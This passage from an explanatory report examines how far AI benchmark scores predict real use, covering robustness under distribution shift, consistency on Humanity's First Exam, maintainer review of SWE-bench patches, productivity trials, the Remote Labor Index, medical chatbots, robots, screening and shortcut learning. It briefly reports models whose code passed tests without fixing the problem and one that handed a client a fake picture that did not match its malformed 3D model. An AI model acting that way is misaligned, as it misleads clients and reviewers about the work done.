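| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

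On CIFAR-10, a bigger model, longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

The probit scale also changes how to interpret the 1.69 slope, which is not evidence that newer models are more robust to harder images. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2019 study fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model lost far fewer percentage points, but both fell by 0.45 on the probit scale. The new images were harder by about the same amount for every model, and that amount lowers accuracy by fewer points near the ceiling. The results still count against overfitting, because it should have made heavily tuned models fall further than the rest.

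Anyone who has already measured several models on the new cases can use a line of this kind to predict how the next model will do on them from its benchmark score. Without those measurements, the line's position is unknown. Saturation also makes the prediction less precise. A score of 98% on 500 items has a 95% interval from about 96.8% to 99.2%. If accuracy on the new cases is 0.45 lower on the probit scale, the predicted accuracy ranges from 92% to 97.5%, which is an interval of 5.5 points rather than 2.4.

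Scores on the original and shifted tests do not always fall along a line. Miller and colleagues' clearest exception is Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in images of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the shifted test uses a hospital that is absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the original test score would not have helped the new hospital choose among them. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

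Later work describes when the relation weakens or reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under shift. For language tasks, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports relations that are straight, kinked or V-shaped, depending on the task, model size and how long the model was trained.

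These results show that the linear relationship between scores on the original and new tests can fail, but not how often it does so in practice. When the task is the same and only the source of the cases changes, it is reasonable to expect better models to stay better. But that expectation is not reliable enough where mistakes would be serious, because no one could have predicted the failure on Camelyon17 from the ordinary scores.

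### Whether rankings transfer

If models' accuracies on the original and rebuilt tests lie along a rising line, the models keep their order even though their scores change. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* argues that the rebuilt ImageNet supports both critics of benchmarks, because the scores were fragile, and defenders, who want something different from a score and can point to the stable ranking.

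In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that under statistical theory, test sets should be kept locked away. Researchers instead put them on the internet and reused them for years, yet the field still advanced. He thinks this worked because the rankings of models replicate even when their scores do not.

His strongest example is *ImageNot* (2024), the dataset mentioned earlier that deliberately matches ImageNet only in size. The main model designs of the ImageNet years rank identically on both datasets, and the sizes of their improvements over earlier designs correlate strongly. However, each design was trained on ImageNot before being tested on it, so only the quality of the design transferred, given suitable training data. Someone who moves an already trained model to new cases needs a different kind of transfer, which the models lacked on Camelyon17.

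Language models lack even the first kind, because nobody outside a company controls what its models train on. Hardt compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) find that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are meant to capture similar skills. When they give every model the same extra training on a benchmark's task before testing it, rankings agree across benchmarks. They report that the table of scores also becomes almost "rank one", meaning that the score of model i on benchmark j is close to a product aᵢ × bⱼ, where aᵢ is a single number for the model and bⱼ is a single number for the benchmark.

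This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from differences in preparation. The harmonised ranking helps a company that plans to train a model further on its own task, but it may not apply to a customer who uses a model as sold, because the models' preparation is uneven. Reversals between benchmarks are easy to find among the latest models. Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the expert questions of HLE-Diamond, but more than five points behind on a single try at the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam.

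Rankings of tools meant to warn of unfamiliar inputs can also fail. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared such detectors across seventeen domains. The detector with the lowest average error failed on ImageNet, and the one with the best worst-case result did badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The usual test material also has problems. One image labelled as far from ImageNet was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet picture.

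### From reworded sums to Humanity's First Exam

In 2024, two studies tested whether language models did as well on new or altered versions of the word problems in GSM8K. For GSM1k, researchers at Scale AI commissioned new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some families of models did clearly worse on these, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the leading models of the time lost little. For GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores differed between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much more when the researchers added a remark that was irrelevant to the answer.

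The models in those studies are now several generations old. The best recent evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark from November 2026 on which the top models' single-try scores were nearly tied. On its elementary mathematics and symbol-handling questions, 18 models averaged 98% on a single try, so simple sums no longer account for most failures. But Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model still missed the detail that made the question different, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

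The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that need the same skill. A variant may rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture, and its answer may differ from the seed's. In one family, the model sees coloured lettering and has to name the colour of each word's second letter, then its third letter, then every vowel, and so on. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

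Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. If c of the n = 6 answers are right, the estimates for k tries are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A prompt with five right answers out of six gets 83% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@4, but only 5/15, or 33%, on pass^4. For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four values of pass^4. The result estimates the chance that all 16 tries, four on each prompt, are right. One slip in six on one prompt is therefore enough to bring a family down to 33%.

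The five best models averaged 85.8% on this 16-try measure. A model that was right 98% of the time, with its failures scattered at random, would get through all 16 tries only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). Most of the five are right less than 98% of the time, so their failures must cluster. The table shows where, using two calculations from the published scores. The first treats all 16 tries as independent. The second takes the model's measured chance of answering one prompt correctly four times and raises it to the fourth power, as if the four prompts in a family were unrelated.

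| Model | One try | 16 tries, all independent | 16 tries, prompts independent | 16 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

Failures cluster mostly on single prompts. A model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again, but it is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other prompts in the family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one prompt that the model failed, and it got the other three right on all six tries. A benchmark with one prompt per family would have missed such a weakness three times out of four.

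Different models often struggle with the same prompt. In one family of four spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, most of them from those 15 models, while the other three prompts drew 11 in total. Seeds and variants were about equally difficult overall, so being a variant does not itself make a prompt hard. The prompts were newly written, though some alter well-known puzzles.

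Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the top 12 models got at least one of the 16 tries right in almost every family. That standard is very easy to meet, and a right answer to one prompt does not show that the model can answer the other three. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries. The share is even higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% with four tries per prompt. In the terms used earlier, its remaining failures look like small gaps in capability that asking again would not fix.

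Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers, typically through a misjudged position or a miscount. More reasoning helped with text but hardly at all with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% at full effort but 74.3% at low effort, below several models that it beats at full effort, so its headline score overstates what users can expect at low effort.

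### How easy were the easy questions?

The benchmark's design makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar filter to the variants with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the prompts were finished, so the filter did not select for their particular mistakes. But new models share many weaknesses with old ones, as the spatial family shows. As Kelly and colleagues say, the 85.8% is a success rate on questions chosen because models tend to fail them, so it does not measure the success rate on everyday requests.

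Four people answered each of 315 candidate seeds with pen and paper, and 80.3% of their answers were right. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with 115 families in which a check found ambiguities or other faults. On the remaining 136 seeds, 90.8% of the human answers were right. This figure is partly a result of the filter, which ruled out any score below 75%. Even so, the 12 best models scored higher, with single-try scores from 91.2% to 97.8% on the full set.

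The study didn't test whether people could get 16 tries in a row right, so it has no human score to compare with the 85.8% and can't show that models are less consistent than people. If people's mistakes were random, a success rate of 90.8% would give them about a 21% chance of getting all 16 right. They would probably do better than that, since they, like models, would tend to fail the same prompts again.

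The results show that people and models find different things hard. People did worst on the mathematical and symbolic seeds (76%) and best on the visual ones (84%), while the models' order was the reverse. Seeds that all four people solved were no easier for models than seeds that only three solved, and restricting the results to the unanimous families left the models' inconsistency almost unchanged. An employer who sees one of these models do something difficult therefore cannot assume, as they could with a person, that it can also do what any person finds easy.

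### Does consistency come with mastery?

More hopefully, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that inconsistency mostly means a task is still hard for a model, and that it fades as the model masters the task. They gave nine open models 100 examples from each of six datasets. Each example came in 24 versions, which differed in wording, the sample answers shown, the randomness setting or stray characters. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 outputs agreed.

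Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, they were 95% to 97% accurate and robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had been scattered at random, they would have been robust on only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that models are already reliable on older, saturated tasks, and that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness separately.

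Despite their contrasting titles, both studies find that errors cluster, and in both the more accurate models are generally more consistent. The trend that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe is probably real, and it gives saturation some practical value, because a model near the maximum score on a sound test is likely to be steadier on that task than a model at 80%.

The study's advice to measure robustness less is harder to accept. Even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of the reviews got more than one verdict across 24 versions with the same meaning. These versions also kept the right answer the same, whereas the variants in Humanity's First Exam could change it, so the study provides little evidence about similar questions with different answers. Accuracy also predicts consistency well across tasks of very different difficulty, but much less well between two models with nearly the same score.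 On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller on 56%.

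## How far do test scores and results in real use diverge?

Rewording a question or rebuilding a test changes only the inputs a system receives. In real use, the grader, the user and the environment can change as well. A client rather than a marking program may judge the result, a patient may describe symptoms in their own words, or a robot may have to work in a cluttered kitchen. Researchers have measured the effects in several fields, but their results don't combine into a single figure for the gap, because some studies measure the share of work that people accept and others measure hours spent or cancers found.

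### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In open-source software projects, programmers called maintainers decide which changes go into the code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests in place of their judgement. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of the two.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they either accepted it or asked for revisions, much as they would in their ordinary work.

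Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also asked them to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

The five models made 475 attempts at the 95 tasks, and 56% of the attempts passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts, or a little over 30% after adjustment for their inconsistency. On average, acceptance was 34.9 points below the automated pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the code that passed the tests was not good enough for the projects.

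The adjustment is the least certain part of the result. With only 47 human-written changes, the 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 18 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large, but no plausible percentage would eliminate the gap.

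The maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests mainly because it was badly written or ignored the project's standards, broke other parts of the program, or did not fix the reported problem. They accepted more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, but also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the problem. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4, though its failures were more often only a matter of code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

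METR repeated the comparison, this time counting any change that a maintainer judged to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of it came from changes that maintainers rejected but considered nearly acceptable.

This comparison is unusually clean because the tasks and the code stayed the same and only the grader changed. The SWE-bench audits found tests that reject correct solutions, but here the tests mostly erred by accepting code that the maintainers rejected. METR also asked the maintainers to review 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and they found acceptable code for only one task.

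METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. Some conditions favoured the models. For example, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though a real project would often have required tests.

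The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24.2-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

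### Developers working with AI tools

Benchmarks usually test a model working alone, but most programmers work alongside one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools saved time for programmers who work this way. According to METR, which ran the trial, the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

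Sixteen developers took part. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, with more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The measure was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

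A negative S means AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

Before any adjustment, tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer on average than tasks that didn't. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were also slightly harder, judging from the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

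Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so probably used it where it didn't help. They also knew their code very well, which left little for the tool to add. The projects were large and complicated, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code. Becker and colleagues present these explanations as suggestive because the trial was too small to test them one by one.

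The trial differed from the benchmark in its users, its environment and what it measured. A model that solves half of a set of tasks alone could still slow down an expert who has to check its work. The trial is good evidence that a high score, users' enthusiasm and experts' forecasts can all suggest that a model speeds up work when it actually slows people down, but its differences from the benchmark mean that it doesn't measure how far SWE-bench scores overstate anything.

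The 19% is also out of date. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, but both intervals include no effect.

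METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many of the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

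Most of these problems would make the measured time saving too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's re-analysis of the data (TFD, 2026), is consistent with this. It estimates a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind they were most likely to withhold.

METR believes developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, but its first trial is a strong reason to distrust such impressions. The direction of the bias in the data is better evidence. Neither is enough to estimate how much time AI saved.

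### Freelance work judged as a client would judge it

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring, editing a video or drawing a floor plan. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the typical price was $200.

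Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. A project counts as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional.

The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Many failures were crude. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one case, the AI produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

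Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new results in July 2026, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the figures Anthropic published in November.

| Results | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Mazeika and colleagues) | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 (Center for AI Safety) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
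| July 2026 (Center for AI Safety) | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 (Hinchcliffe) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects, with a 95% interval from roughly 35% to 48%. It is well above the scores of the other leading models, with Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The 2025 systems had no such critic, so some of the increase comes from removing limits that the earlier set-up had placed on the models.

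Even so, GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% is far below its 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Someone who knew only the mathematics score could not have guessed the other one. The 77-point gap doesn't measure how much Astra's performance drops outside the test, because the tasks differ in several ways at once. Those behind the lower score have inputs that include audio, video and three-dimensional models, take place on a desktop full of specialist software, and are graded by a client's standard.

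The time a project takes a person also does little to predict whether a model can complete it. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything slightly better. They could finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

The choice of grader matters here as much as it did in METR's merge study. Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier models. But it was far too lenient on two newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%.

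In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a three-dimensional model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, together with a malformed model that did not match it. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice the problem, and AI judges are weak at operating such software for the same reasons that AI workers are. Supplying the fake picture was a problem of conduct as well as skill, since a client would reasonably expect the picture to show the model. The AI judge still ranked the systems almost correctly, so it was useful for tracking relative progress.

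The Remote Labor Index leaves much of a freelancer's job untested. Its projects exclude teamwork and conversations with the client, and cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelancing site. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on the index to go along with practical usefulness, but not to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Burnham takes the same view of GDPval.

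To approximate a real job, Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the background information themselves, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

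The 65% is compatible with the failure to meet the employee standard, because work that satisfies about two-thirds of the criteria may save an employee a lot of time and still need that employee to finish it. A company that wants a first draft would find this result useful, but one that wants to replace the employee would not.

### Members of the public with medical questions

The largest drop in any of these studies came from changing who used the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

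When given the ten situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question.

Both halves of the comparison used the same models and medical situations, but in one half a person decided what to tell the chatbot and how to interpret its reply. People often left out details that mattered. The chatbots also tended to mention several possibilities, and users did not reliably pick the right one. Some of the gap therefore arose because users changed the inputs, and some arose after the model had already given a correct answer.

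The gap is at least 60 points for naming a condition but only about 12 for deciding what to do, because the models were not very good at the second task even when tested alone. Deciding what to do probably matters more to a patient, so the 60-point figure overstates the practical loss.

Bean's team also tried replacing the human participants with language models playing patients, but these simulations did not predict how the real people would fail. That is a problem for developers who hope to test conversations cheaply, since a simulated user may describe symptoms more completely than a worried person does.

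These figures may not apply to current models or real patients. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were acting out a situation they had read about, and someone who is actually ill might describe the symptoms better or worse. A higher score on medical exam questions would not show that the exchange between user and model had improved.

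### Robots in simulations, factories and homes

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives success rates for robots of 89.4% on a simulated benchmark and 12% on "real household tasks". The details don't support the conclusion that a robot loses 77 percentage points when it leaves the laboratory.

The 89.4% is the best result on 18 tasks from RLBench, which tests short actions such as picking up or stacking objects. Developers can train on 100 demonstrations of each task. The 12% appears to come from a 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, in which the winning team completed 12.4% of the tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K contains household activities that people said they would like a robot to do, but like RLBench, it is a simulation. The robot has to move around a virtual home and carry out a long sequence of actions.

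The two numbers come from different tasks and different systems, and neither comes from a robot in someone's house. The main difference is what the robot has to do. The length of the task alone could produce a large gap. A robot that succeeded at each step 89.4% of the time would complete a job of 19 independent steps only 12% of the time (0.894¹⁹). Even when the judges gave partial credit for the finished parts of each task, the winning team scored only about 26%.

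Both figures are also about a year old. Hinchcliffe reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a general-purpose model controls two robot arms, again in simulation.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives better evidence of how the environment affects performance. It estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do much of a driver's or warehouse worker's job but little of a nurse's or general repairer's, even under highly controlled conditions. Price also limits their use. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of job tasks, so even a robot that works reliably outside the laboratory may hardly be used.

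Companies have had the most success where they could keep the environment close to what their machines were prepared for. According to Stanford HAI, a humanoid robot called Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts during 11 months at a BMW factory. Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week by late 2025. City streets are much less predictable than a factory, but Waymo chose places with generally good weather and kept staff who could step in remotely. These choices shrink the gap between tests and real use by limiting the situations the cars must handle on their own, so Waymo's record is little evidence of how they would perform in snowstorms.

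### Mammography in ordinary screening

AI can also perform as well in ordinary use as its test results suggest. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists examine each set of X-ray images. In the AI group, a program first estimated the risk of cancer from the images. One radiologist then examined the lower-risk cases, and two examined the highest-risk ones. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

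The trial measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, count as missed. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and missed 82, a sensitivity of 80.5%. In the other group, it found 262 and missed 93, a sensitivity of 73.8%. The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

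Screening with AI improved sensitivity more clearly than it reduced missed cancers. It found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (those that appear between screenings), a 12% reduction that could easily be due to chance. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Most of the 76 would probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding them earlier is valuable only if they were dangerous, and the trial has not yet shown how many were.

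It did show that AI can replace much of the second radiologist's work without detection getting worse, which is useful in a country short of radiologists. The trial has no benchmark score to compare with its results, so it doesn't show how much performance the program lost between development and use. Two conditions that the Oxford participants lacked help to explain why the program worked. It received the kind of image it was built for, in a standard format, and trained specialists interpreted its output and made the final decision.

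The trial also tested the whole system, including the radiologists, in the programme that would use it. A hospital with different X-ray machines or less experienced readers would still have to check its own results, since the tumour-detection models on Camelyon17 failed at a new hospital.

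## Why can a system pass a test and behave differently in a new situation?

Some of the tumour-detection models on Camelyon17 did well at familiar hospitals and failed at a new one. Training adjusts a model until its answers fit a set of examples, and an ordinary test checks its answers on more examples from the same source. Many different rules can fit all of those examples and still disagree about other cases. (Philosophers discuss a more general form of this problem, in which any finite set of cases fits endlessly many rules.)

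Suppose a developer has two classifiers that tell cows from camels. One uses only the background and labels grass "cow" and sand "camel". The other uses the animal's shape and is right 98% of the time everywhere. In the test pictures, 99% of the cows stand on grass and 99% of the camels on sand, so the background classifier scores 99%. In another country, only 70% of the animals stand on their usual ground, so the background classifier scores 70%, while the shape classifier still scores 98%.

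A developer who goes by the test score would choose the background classifier. A bigger test from the same source would only make that choice look safer, because with 50,000 pictures the one-point lead is about 13 times its standard error. A model that could use both clues would have the same problem. If the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, the background classifier is right in about two-thirds of the test pictures on which they disagree, so the model would score best by following the background in those cases.

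The average test score hides evidence of the problem. Of 500 test pictures, about five show an animal on the wrong background. The background classifier misclassifies all five, while the shape classifier gets nearly all of them right. Anyone who scored those five separately would notice the difference, but they would first have to suspect that the background mattered.

### Shortcuts

The background rule is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks came from shortcuts.

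Researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked like.

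At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures showed that the researchers wanted it to use shape. The network's design helped determine which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same features all over a picture, could not have used this location rule.

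Systems built for practical use have also learned shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions while using little information about the patient's lungs.

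More data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut if all of it contains the misleading pattern. A test can expose the shortcut if it includes cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as a cow on a beach. However, someone has to think of the right cases. For example, a test with varied locations would not have exposed a network that counted white pixels.

### Fifty models with the same score

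If 98% of the animals in the cow example stood on their usual ground, both classifiers would score 98% and the test would give no reason to prefer either. This is underspecification, where many different learned rules fit the training and test data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from cases where the wrong rule scores better on the test. Two models trained in the same way should go wrong in the same way in those cases, but with underspecification they may go wrong differently, because arbitrary details of the training determine which rule each one learns.

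To look for such differences, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The researchers also took a partly trained version of BiT, a larger classifier, and finished training it 30 times, again varying only random choices. They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, heavily distorted ones, and pictures from ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

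| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but on pixelated ones their accuracies would typically range from about 15% to 24%. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would have helped little, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between ordinary scores and scores on the distorted pictures. This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because those lines show a trend across models with very different ordinary scores and can't predict differences between models whose ordinary scores are the same.

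However, underspecification explains only a small part of the drop. Every ResNet-50 copy lost more than about 45 points on pixelated pictures, while the copies' scores differed by only a few points. They differed even less on ObjectNet. The large loss that all the copies share must have another cause, such as a shortcut they all learned or pictures that are harder to recognise.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. In one pair of copies, the predicted probabilities of disease matched the actual rates about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but the two copies differed considerably on the new one. A clinic with that camera could not have told from the standard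 test results which copy to install.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models get far more varied training than the small networks of 2020, which learned narrow tasks, but they may still take shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut based on sentence patterns, meaning the order of parts of speech such as adverb, verb and noun. They gave OLMo-2, an open family of language models, extra training on pairs of related names, such as Paris and France. Each kind of relation always came in its own sentence pattern, with one pattern for linking a place to its country, for example, and another for linking a work to its genre.

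Three sizes of the model were right 92% to 94% of the time on familiar combinations. When the researchers put a pair into the pattern of another subject, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with one billion. The models also scored at least 90% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the sentence's pattern, so the change in meaning made hardly any difference.

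The pattern was not enough by itself, since accuracy was only 13% to 24% when the familiar pattern was filled with random words of the right grammatical type. The experiment also made the pattern an unusually useful clue. Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that two things were related, so the wording did not show whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The result shows that language models will learn such a clue when it is in the training data, but it is weaker evidence of how common such clues are in ordinary training data.

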